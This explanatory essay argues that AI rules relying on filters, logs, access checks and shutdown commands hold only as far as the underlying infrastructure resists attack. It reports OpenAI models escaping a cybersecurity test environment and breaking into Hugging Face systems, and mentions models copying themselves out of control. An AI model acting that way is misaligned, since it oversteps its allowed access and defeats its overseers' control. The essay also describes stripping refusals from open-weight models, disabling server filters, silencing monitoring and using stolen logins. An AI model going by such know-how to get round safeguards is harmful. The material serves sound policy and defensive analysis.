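# Why AI regulation depends on the cybersecurity of training and deployment infrastructure

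## What the argument says and which systems it concerns

Many rules on artificial intelligence depend on computers to carry them out. A law or company policy may require a filter that blocks certain requests, or a log that records how a developer trained a model. Researchers and government agencies have argued in recent years that such rules are only as reliable as the computers that carry them out, because someone who breaks into those computers can stop a rule from working even though it remains in force.

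If a rule requires a company to block requests for help in making biological weapons, the company carries it out with software on a server. A user's question travels to a data centre, where a small program called a filter scores how likely it is to concern weapons. If the score is above a certain threshold, which some employee's account has permission to change, the server sends back a refusal. Otherwise the question goes on to the AI model, another filter checks the answer, and the server writes the exchange to a log. Companies arrange the details differently, but an inspector checking whether a company obeys the rule ends up asking about these parts, including whether the filter was running, at the right threshold, in front of every copy of the model.

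### How developers train and deploy a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The weights start out random. The developer runs *training data* through the model, at first mostly text from public sources, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the next word better. This stage, *pre-training*, can use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Their processing power is called *compute*. In the next stage, *post-training*, the developer uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples and human ratings to train the model to converse and to refuse certain requests. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it or train it further.

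*Deployment* means loading copies of the weights onto chips and letting users send requests, normally through an interface (an API) that passes text in and out without exposing the weights. *Control systems* are whatever the developer puts around the model to limit, monitor or stop it, such as filters, access checks, logs and shutdown commands. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a survey of the technical tools that regulators would need, points out that a product such as ChatGPT combines several models and components, including input and output filters, and that these keep changing after release. The version now running may therefore differ from the one an auditor tested.

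A refusal and a filter can look the same to a user, but an attacker who copies a model's weights copies only the refusal. The refusal behavior is trained into the weights, though anyone who has them can train it away. The filter runs separately, on the developer's server.

The infrastructure also extends well beyond the data centre. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim use the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020. Its paper had 31 authors, and each developer had a laptop and needed some access to the models. Code usually ran on cloud servers, other systems handled data and testing, and an API served outsiders. The core of the Linux operating system, one of very many components, has over 20 million lines of code. Ladish and Heim consider people generally the weakest part, since an intruder can deceive a help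 desk without having to defeat any software.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can run these models without going through the developer's server, so there may be no filter for an intruder to switch off. As Adam Jones writes in *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024), a list of AI governance practices, people can cheaply remove the models' safeguards, and nobody can recall the files. Security during training still matters, because tampered training data affects every downloaded copy.

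### Three ways to break a rule

Security engineers group their aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden tampering with models, applies these categories to AI. Each category has a matching risk, and each risk defeats the weapons rule in a different way.

| Aim | Meaning for an AI system | Risk | What becomes of the weapons rule |
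|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Weights, training data and users' messages stay secret | Extracting information | A thief runs the model on other machines, with no filter in front of it |
| Integrity | Weights, data and infrastructure stay free of unauthorised changes | Altering data | The model answers a weapons request whenever a hidden cue is present, or the log shows refusals that never happened |
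| Availability | Systems work when someone needs them | Disabling protections | The filter stops, and requests go straight to the model |

The last row fits less neatly than the others. Banerjee and Aarne regard availability as the aim that market incentives already protect, because an outage costs a company revenue and annoys its customers. That is plausible for the service as a whole but much less so for a safeguard. When a filter fails, the service keeps running and most customers notice nothing, so lost revenue and complaints don't alert the company. An intruder may also disable the filter by editing a setting, in which case a loss of integrity causes the loss of availability.

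Integrity poses a separate difficulty because models learn their behaviour during training. In ordinary software, people write each instruction, and a security tool can flag a line that has changed. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned training examples leave no comparable trace, because their effect spreads through the weights along with everything else the model learned.

### The argument step by step

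Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some rules on AI take effect through technical controls, such as filters, logs and access checks.
2. Those controls run on infrastructure: chips, networks, software, data stores and staff accounts.
3. An attacker who controls the infrastructure can switch the controls off, go round them or falsify what they report.
4. So these rules hold only as far as the infrastructure holds.

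Controls run on infrastructure almost by definition. The "some" at the start matters more than it seems to, because Reuel and colleagues accept that many problems in AI governance may need mainly non-technical solutions. Even for a task that sounds technical, such as checking where chips are, they mention proposals to have people physically inspect the data centre. Physical inspection has its own weaknesses, but it isn't vulnerable to software flaws.

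The argument depends mostly on its claim about attackers, which is too simple as stated. An intruder may control only part of an infrastructure, and a single hijacked account might reach only the logs. Defenders can also make a breach detectable when they can't prevent it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and partner agencies in other countries advise developers, in their guidelines for secure AI development, to compute and share cryptographic hashes of their model files as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so a regulator who has it can later detect a swapped model. The law also still applies after a break-in. A company still has to answer for a filter that failed, and the prospect of prison still deters some employees.

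This is why it helps to separate two versions of the conclusion. In the strong form, rules on AI are ineffective without security. In the weak form, they lose effect as security weakens. A rough formula shows where they part. Let *p* be the chance that a control is intact when somebody tries to misuse the model, *e* the share of attempts that the rule stops while the control is intact, and *r* the share that it still stops, through penalties or detection, once the control has failed. The rule then stops this share of all attempts:

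*p·e* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

The strong form of the argument is that *r* is zero, while the weak form requires only that *r* is smaller than *e*. With invented figures of 0.9 for *e* and 0.3 for *r*, a fall in *p* from 0.95 to 0.5 lowers the share from 87% to 60%. With *r* at zero, the same fall lowers it from about 86% to 45%. The loss is large in both cases, but under the weak form some means of regulating remains. The strong form also fits hardly any developer, since every serious company has some security. Regulators need to know how much effect a rule loses for a given weakness, and that question arises only under the weak form.

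A developer can repair a failed filter and restore *p*, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, so *p* stays at zero for whoever runs the stolen copy. The other term shrinks too, because people who obtained weights by theft would not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely.

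The strong form of the argument is therefore almost literally true for a rule that requires someone to watch every running copy of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers this case. Monitoring how people use a model works only if the monitors see all of its use, so a single leak of the weights would end the monitoring of that model. One promising way to make all use visible is to keep the weights in a few known data centres, under security strong enough that another country could verify it.

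### Where the argument comes from

The idea entered AI through people worried about catastrophe, who at first treated regulation as a side issue. Ladish and Heim wrote their essay as a sequel to a 2019 post by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser on careers in information security. Ladish worked on the security team at Anthropic, an AI company, and Heim worked on AI governance at GovAI, a research organisation. They feared that hackers, especially those working for states, would steal the research behind artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as people across most tasks). Theft would give incautious groups such systems and put more pressure on careful groups to hurry. They quote an official American definition of information security that covers disruption and modification as well as disclosure, but most of the essay concerns theft. The essay adds to the argument about regulation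 by giving a reason to doubt that the infrastructure is secure. Systems with so many parts and people are very hard to defend, and most past attempts to protect secrets of this order failed, including the Manhattan Project's.

Governments took up the theme in 2023 and put it much more strongly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart CISA developed the guidelines mentioned above with 21 other agencies and ministries, and NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security* reports that agencies from 17 other countries agreed to endorse them. The agencies call cybersecurity "a necessary precondition" for the safety, privacy and reliability of AI systems, among other qualities. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* calls it "an essential precondition". Read literally, these phrases express the strong form of the argument.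 But they concern the safety of AI systems, and it takes a further step to conclude that regulation depends on cybersecurity. The agencies also assert their claim in an introduction without arguing for it.

Reuel and colleagues took that step cautiously. They write that better security can strengthen many kinds of governance by "reducing the risk of regulatory requirements being subverted". For example, a developer that trained on sensitive personal data complies with a data-protection law only while the data stay confidential. They add that theft of a model may undermine measures meant to protect customers and national security, and that some schemes for checking what chips are doing assume that nobody has tampered with the chips. This is the weak form of the argument. They offer it as a reason for research and don't estimate how much poor security would weaken any rule. They also note that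 giving outsiders broad access to an AI system, which other parts of governance may call for, can conflict with keeping it secure.

Jones makes a related point about controls inside the company. He includes internal change management under cyber and information security, meaning that decisions to train or deploy a model should be properly authorised and meet the other safety requirements. A rule that a safety board must approve each release does little if one engineer's account can release a model alone. Jones doesn't generalise from this, and he lists security as one of many practices.

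By 2026 the discussion had moved from whether security matters to what to fix first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in the resulting ranking by importance. The lead author and two others work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and according to the disclosure statement, the recommendations could enlarge its market. For that reason, RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had the paper independently reviewed. The paper still reports what well-placed people think is urgent, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

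### The kinds of attacker

How well the infrastructure withstands attack depends on the attacker. Ladish and Heim think defending an AI project against ordinary criminals is difficult, but not extraordinarily so. Even attackers with modest means can do a lot of damage. The intruders who took over Elon Musk's and Bill Gates's Twitter accounts in 2020 were probably teenagers who had manipulated a few employees. Criminals mostly want money, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to use ransomware or steal weights rather than secretly change a model's behaviour, because such changes would be hard to sell. They think terrorist groups are somewhat more likely to attempt such changes, but only by crude means.

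**Insiders** already have the access that others would have to steal. Some have a grievance or a cause, and a foreign intelligence service may have recruited others. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence the internal review afterwards. Insiders are a difficult category for regulation because they include the people the rule binds. Ordinary cybersecurity protects a company from intruders, but a regulator also needs the filter and the log to withstand the company itself if its managers find the rule expensive. A firm's own security team is poorly placed to provide that protection.

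**States** are the most capable attackers. They can fund long operations, exploit previously unknown software flaws, recruit a target's staff and compromise its suppliers. Ladish and Heim cite a 2011 to 2013 campaign in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies and stole designs. Fear of exposure and retaliation restrains states somewhat. Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can handle these threats alone, and RAND reserves the top level of its security scale for them.

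**AI agents**, programs in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, are the newest systems the argument concerns. An agent works inside the infrastructure by design, often with permission to run code there. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models already expects companies to guard against a model that copies itself out of their control. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne still thought that models probably lacked the ability to sabotage the training of their successors. A month later, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker carried out this break-in, though it was a different act from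 corrupting a successor.

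## Which rules depend on secure systems, and how far

A break-in by one of these attackers weakens some rules more than others, depending on what enforces them. An intruder can switch off a software filter but can't stop a court from enforcing a rule. Most AI rules rely partly on software and partly on people who can act without it, and the mix varies widely.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI rules from the EU, the US and China with the technical tools they depend on, and found many of the tools underdeveloped or missing. That has partly changed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that fifteen rely on technology that at least one of four large providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) already uses. This doesn't show that the tools would withstand a capable opponent, which Ansari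 assesses separately.

The table lists nine kinds of rule, with the control that carries each one out and what happens when someone breaches it.

| Rule | Control that carries it out | Component it relies on | Security property needed | What a breach does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Trained refusals, filters | Weights, filter servers | Integrity and availability; confidentiality of the weights | The model answers requests it should refuse, or a thief runs it unfiltered |
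| Limits on who may use a model | Accounts and identity checks | Login systems, accounts of staff and contractors | Confidentiality of credentials and weights | Excluded people use the model under another name |
| Notification above a training-compute threshold | A count of the computation used | Chip and cloud records | Integrity | The count comes out too low, and the regulator never hears of the model |
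| Tests before release | Evaluation of a particular version | Test systems, results, model files | Integrity | The results describe a different model from the one on sale |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring, and staff who report what they find | Logs and alerts | Integrity and availability | Nobody notices the incident, or the report is wrong |
| Data protection | Access limits and deletion | Data stores, and the model itself | Confidentiality | Personal data get out |
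| Powers to order a shutdown | A command that ends access or stops a run | Every machine that holds the weights | Availability; confidentiality of the weights | The command fails, or a copy elsewhere keeps running |
| Liability for harm | Courts and insurers | Logs, contracts, witnesses | Integrity of the evidence | A victim has more trouble proving the case |
| Bans on particular uses | Inspectors and courts | Records of use, documents, witnesses | Integrity of the evidence | Investigators lose one source of proof |

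### Rules that take effect while the model runs

Required safeguards, limits on users and shutdown powers all act on a running model, so anyone who defeats one of these controls immediately defeats the rule that requires it. Sometimes this takes no attack. Ansari describes differences in how the four providers filter their models' output. Anthropic applies its filters on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a free moderation service that its business customers call separately, so a customer who leaves out that call has no such filter. A law that merely required "output filtering" would cover both arrangements, even though the provider controls the filter in the first and the customer controls it in the second.

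A single login can be enough to defeat limits on who may use a model. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because it considered the model so capable at cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, members of a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement. They used the credentials of one member, an Anthropic contractor, along with public information from a data leak at another company. The harm was slight, since the group built simple websites with the model and Anthropic found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. But a hostile group could have used the same login.

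A government can get a model shut down quickly while the developer controls every copy. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company had to disable both models for all its customers. The shutdown reached far more people than the order named, presumably because Anthropic had no quick and reliable way to tell which customers were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

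*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their preview access to Mythos after the order, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Anthropic could at least find out who still had access and decide what to do about them. If someone had stolen a copy of the model, Anthropic could not have identified its users or cut them off.

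### Rules about information

Rules on notification, testing and incident reporting give a regulator information but don't restrict what a model can do. An attacker, or the company itself, can defeat these rules by falsifying that information.

The regulator relies mostly on the developer's own count of training compute. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed to verify whether anyone was training a large model. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists detectability among the reasons for regulating compute, so a regulator may get some idea of compute use from outside the company.

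Tests before release help only if the company releases the same model that was tested. Ansari finds that all four providers publish evaluation results, but none in a form that would reveal tampering. A company could skip the test, substitute another model or leave out the bad results. Reuel and colleagues describe a possible remedy in their 2025 survey. The developer loads the whole system into protected processors, an auditor examines it there, and the processors issue a certificate of what they were running. Later answers to users also carry a certificate, which won't match the first if anyone has changed the system since the audit. The scheme takes a lot of extra computation, and developers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them.

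Incident reporting doesn't depend entirely on the developer's logs, because the people harmed often notice. A company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, will usually have logs of its own. But when the harm is secret, as when an intruder quietly copies some files, the developer's logs may be the only record, and the intruder may have edited them.

Data protection differs from the other rules because a leak of personal data is itself the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A leak doesn't always require an intruder, because language models can reveal personal data from their training to users who phrase their requests in the right way. Authorities can fine the company afterwards, but nobody can make the data secret again.

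### Rules that need little technical security

Liability rules and bans on particular uses depend least on the security of AI systems. Suppose an AI system at a hospital recommends ten times the right dose and a patient dies. Even if someone has tampered with the developer's servers, a court can still examine the prescription, the post-mortem and the nurses' testimony, and it can order compensation months later. Or suppose a law forbids employers to use AI to judge their workers' moods. An inspector can visit the office, question the staff and read the contract with the software supplier. This evidence remains available even if an intruder destroys the supplier's logs.

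*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives liability a similar role. It lists what hardware, software, institutions and liability could each do about five threats from open-weight models. Liability has an entry against all five, while software has none against evasion of sanctions. For the removal of safeguards, the entry is that a company that deploys the altered model can face product liability in the EU. Gomes also concedes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but does nothing about non-commercial misuse. So the rules that depend least on security are also weak against the kinds of misuse that worry people most. An anonymous thief abroad has little reason to fear a lawsuit, unlike a company with assets and a reputation, and the damages from a real catastrophe could exceed anything the company could pay.

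Courts and inspectors still need evidence they can trust, mainly about who did what with which system. In the hospital case, the verdict depends on whether the developer shipped a faulty version or an intruder altered a good one, and perhaps only the developer's records can show which happened. The 2025 survey by Reuel and colleagues describes a related problem with AI-generated pictures. Anyone can easily remove the data that record a picture's origin, and the hidden marks that tie a picture to a particular model may also be easy to fake.

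Cryptographic signatures are more effective. A provider can sign the commands, known as tool calls, that an AI agent sends to other software. Ansari rates this as at least partly effective against every adversary to whom it applies, because a user can't forge a signature without the key. But the provider holds the key, so a signature is weaker evidence in a lawsuit against the provider. A legislature could reduce this problem by telling courts to presume that any records a company can't produce would have hurt its case.

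### A simple calculation

For rules that do depend on a technical control, it helps to compare a better safeguard with better security. The following figures are only illustrative, and no one has measured them.

Suppose that a safeguard, while it works, prevents a share *e* of the harm that people would otherwise do with a model. Let *b* be the probability of a breach that cancels the safeguard. The share of harm prevented is then

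*e*(1 − *b*)

This is the earlier formula with harm in place of attempts, *b* in place of 1 − *p*, and *r* = 0, which means the rule has no effect after a breach.

| | *e* | *b* | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.10 | 85.5% |
| Better safeguard | 0.99 | 0.10 | 89.1% |
| Better security | 0.95 | 0.01 | 94.05% |

Improving the safeguard raises the share of harm prevented by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.55 for improving security. Even a perfect safeguard would prevent only 90% of the harm if the chance of a breach stayed at 10%.

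This result depends on the example's starting values. The safeguard is already very good and security is middling, so security has more room to improve. If *e* were 0.6 and *b* were 0.02 instead, the safeguard would prevent 58.8% of the harm, and perfect security would add only 1.2 percentage points.

Some real rules probably look more like that. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold, one of which is to use more compute each time the model answers a question. Better security doesn't prevent any of them. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research firm, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited, which they could do without hacking anything.

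It may be hard to keep *b* low because a control can depend on many components. Suppose a control needs twenty, from the login system to the log store, and each works with a probability of 98%, independently of the rest. The probability that all twenty work together is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

The risk of theft also accumulates over time, and a theft cannot be undone. If the chance that someone steals a model's weights is 5% a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If three companies hold models of similar ability and each runs the same risk independently, the chance that at least one of them loses its model within five years is 54%. By contrast, a filter that has the same 5% yearly chance of failing, but that engineers can fix within a month, loses less than half a percent of its effect on average.

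### Where the calculation misleads

The weakest assumption is that components fail independently. Breaches tend to happen together, because one stolen administrator account may open many systems at once. A control that needs all its parts works more often when failures coincide than when they are independent. If the twenty components always failed at the same time, the control would work 98% of the time. Depending on how the failures overlap, the true figure could be anywhere between 60% and 98%, so the 67% above is near the low end.

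The effect is reversed for layers that back each other up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent harm. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai are writing about ways to make AI systems behave safely, but the same arithmetic applies to filters and access checks.

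Real systems fall in between, and a single shared weakness can account for most of the risk. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that somebody takes over an account that can disable all three, the chance of total failure rises to about 2.1%. A fourth such layer under the same account would lower it only to about 2.0%, so splitting up the account's powers would make more sense than adding a layer.

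Using AI to guard AI may create this kind of weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models grow more capable. If a developer uses closely related models to answer users, filter the answers and review the logs, it may have fewer independent layers of protection than its diagrams show.

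Layered safeguards help against many attacks. Ansari distinguishes restrictions trained into the weights, checks in the software around the model, and measures that the provider applies from outside, such as suspending an account. Someone who retrains a model through the provider's service can remove the trained restrictions, but the outside measures stay in place. If the weights are stolen, however, the thief can run the model without the software checks or the outside measures. A developer can therefore have excellent layered defences against misuse by its customers and still have a single point of failure in the security of its weights.

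The formula also assumes that a breach lets everyone who might misuse the model avoid the filter. If only one intelligence service has a copy, a fraudster using the official website still faces the filter. If *s* is the share of potential harm that comes from people who can exploit the breach, the share prevented becomes *e*(1 − *b·s*). With *e* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.10, the result is 94.05% when *s* is 0.1 and 86.45% when *s* is 0.9.

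The value of *s* may be large, because the people best able to break in may also be the most dangerous users. Ansari's ratings show that protection declines quickly as attackers become more capable. The next table gives the number of controls, out of twenty, that Ansari considers adequate against each type of attacker.

| Opponent's capability | Opponent is a user | Opponent runs the model |
|---|---|---|
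| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

The count is zero mostly because a state can run a model on its own machines and leave out any filters and logs it likes. A state that had stolen the weights could do the same. These are Ansari's own judgements, and a second rater checked only how ready seven of the controls were for use, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The general pattern is easier to believe, since the providers designed many of these controls for ordinary customers.

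On the other hand, attackers who can steal a model may not need to. A state with its own developers can train one, and Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. Anthropic made a similar point about the June order, saying that the capability behind it was "widely available from other models", including one of OpenAI's (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards caused little extra harm and withdrawing the model prevented little.

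### Door locks and stolen copies

One objection to this argument is that a rule can be useful even when security is imperfect. Gomes, writing about safeguards built into AI chips, compares them to door locks, which don't stop every burglary but are still a necessary part of protecting a house. Gomes would judge a measure by whether it makes evasion meaningfully more costly and complicated. By that standard, the safeguard in the calculation's starting case is worth having, since it prevents 85.5% of the harm despite a one-in-ten chance of a breach.

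Anthropic made the same argument in June. It suspected that no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that withdrawing models over flaws as narrow as the one in Fable 5 would "essentially halt" new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic sells the models in question, but the logic doesn't depend on that, because a regulator that insisted on perfect controls would have to forbid nearly everything.

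The comparison with locks breaks down because a stolen model can be copied. A burglar who steals a television has only one to sell, and the householder can change the lock. A stolen model, like an open-weight one, cannot be recalled, and Gekker and colleagues point out that the thief could pass an unrestricted version on to others. A lock that fails once in twenty years may be fine for a television but quite inadequate for a model, because a single theft could make the model available to many people.

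This reply is strong, but not every theft is a total loss, because a thief still needs chips. Ansari notes that the largest models have usually needed tightly connected clusters, although newer designs, and networks that split the work among many machines, are weakening that barrier. The advantage of having a stolen model also shrinks over time. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after two years a rival could match the model with about a ninth of the original compute. Security that only delays a theft by two years therefore still protects the model for much of the time when having it is a special advantage.

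The strong form of the argument, that a rule stops nothing once its security fails, therefore holds for only part of the table. It applies to required safeguards, limits on users and shutdown powers when someone steals the weights of a model that isn't available elsewhere. Even then, these rules fail only for the people who have the stolen copy, unless the thief publishes it. A filter that fails for an afternoon matters much less, and a court can still hear a case after any of these breaches. A developer with a limited security budget would do well to spend the largest share on protecting the weights and personal data, because it can't repair those losses.

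## Disabling a model's protections

A model hosted on its operator's servers usually has several protections against giving users harmful answers. Only one is part of the model itself, so which protections an attacker can disable depends on whether they have access to the servers, a settings page or the weights.

### The layers around a hosted model

One filter checked the weapons request described in the first section before it reached the model, and another checked the model's response. Operators can combine these filters with four more protections. Before the first filter, they can check who the user is by requiring anything from an email address to proof of identity. The model itself may refuse the request. Afterwards, monitoring software can look for patterns across many conversations, including some that no single message would reveal, and the operator can suspend the account.

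Not every operator uses every layer, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of frontier closed models often rely on a combination like this. Of the six layers, only the trained refusals are in the weights.

| Protection | Where it sits | What someone with access to the servers can do | On a copy outside the company |
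|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Servers | Give an excluded person an account | Gone |
| Input filter | Servers | Switch it off, or exempt one account | Gone |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Little, short of swapping in another version of the model | Present until somebody trains them away |
| Output filter | Servers | Switch it off, or exempt one account | Gone |
| Monitoring | Servers | Silence the alerts or erase the records | Gone |
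| Account suspension | Servers | Reinstate the account | Gone, since there is no account |

An intruder with full control of the servers can defeat five of the six protections at once. An insider who changes a setting usually defeats fewer, but the change is harder to spot because staff have ordinary reasons to adjust a threshold or exempt a trusted customer. The operator can require a second person to approve such changes. It can also send its own service a forbidden request every few minutes and raise an alarm if the service answers. This test would catch a filter that is off for everyone, whatever the reason.

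The refusals aren't entirely safe on the operator's servers either, because some operators let customers train a hosted model further. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service for less than $0.20. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that further training on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it.

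### Versions without safeguards

Developers also deliberately keep versions of their models that lack these protections. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" variants, which don't have the guardrails of the public ones. Evaluators use these variants because they want to know what a model can do once somebody gets past its refusals. A model that declines every question about pathogens scores zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if it could answer all of them.

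Developers who plan to publish their weights have even more reason to test a model with its protections disabled. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary, before release, to retrain the model as a malicious user would and measure what it can then do. They cite research in which OpenAI adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the added risk. So a rule that requires thorough testing leads developers to build the version that would do the most damage in the wrong hands.

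A thief who copies a model's weights gains little from getting a version without refusals, because refusals are easy to remove. Such a version matters much more to someone who can send requests to a model but can't copy it, such as an ordinary employee or an outsider with a stolen login. Transformer raises the possibility of a malicious insider or an outsider exploiting weak security, though it reports no case of either. The July attack on Hugging Face didn't require human misuse, because OpenAI's models were running without guardrails in an internal test when they broke out.

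A rule that covers only the filters on public services does not apply to these versions. An inspector would need to ask how many exist, who can use them, and whether anyone logs their use. The developer can limit the exposure by running them on separate machines and deleting them after the tests.

### The Financial Times test

Of the six layers, only trained refusals come with a downloaded open-weight model. In May 2026 the Financial Times (FT) and Alice, an AI safety group, published a test of how quickly these refusals can be removed. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the FT report as carried by the Irish Times, describes the results for two models. The FT removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using software that anyone could download and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original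 had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse. The report gives no time for altering Gemma 3.

The software's author told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a newer Google model, within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own, and he has an obvious interest in reporting large ones.

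Google replied that the technique is a known challenge for all open models and that the company rigorously evaluates its own before launch. GitHub, which hosts the software, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because it says such code has educational value and benefits security researchers overall. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Alice had not told any of the three companies about its findings before sharing them with the FT.

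The report doesn't state how many prompts the testers used, whether the answers were correct, or whether a search engine would have done as well, so it provides little evidence of how much harm the altered models could do. But a single success is enough to show that a safeguard can be removed, and a newspaper removed this one in less than ten minutes. A rule that requires a published model to refuse weapons requests is effective only against users who don't alter the model.

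### Safeguards built to survive modification

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with poor results until recently. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites findings that even the best such methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, each of which slightly adjusts the model's weights.

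In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats during training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a program that searched every document for terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A two-stage filter also had a small language model judge some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. This filter used less than 1% of the computation that training took.

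To measure the result, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard set was easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while blind guessing among four options would score 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

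The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood.

That is a large improvement, but the attack still took only about 17 hours on two chips, which a criminal group could afford. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. Filtering only removes what a model has memorised, so the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

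It is also unclear how widely filtering works. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work for whole fields of science, but much less well for narrow topics or for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. One attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attacking a computer and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

Filtering matters for rules that depend on security because it still works after a break-in. Nobody can switch it off on a server, and a thief who copies the weights gets a model that still lacks the filtered knowledge. In the formula from the first section, filtering raises *r*, the share of attempts that a rule still stops once its controls have failed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the operator of a hosted model could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted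 users. A thief would then have to steal both the weights and the database. The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data, which is a separate security problem.

### The dispute over open-weight models

If refusals can be removed in minutes and filtering covers only some subjects, it's hard to see what a rule on developers can achieve after a model is public. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that laws such as the EU's AI Act were written mainly for models that the developer still controls. For example, a duty to protect the weights from theft has no purpose after the developer has published them. De Gregorio considers a requirement that developers prevent modification technically infeasible.

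A legislature could put the duty on whoever alters the model instead. But under the European Commission's guidelines, as Gomes points out, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. Removing the safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant.

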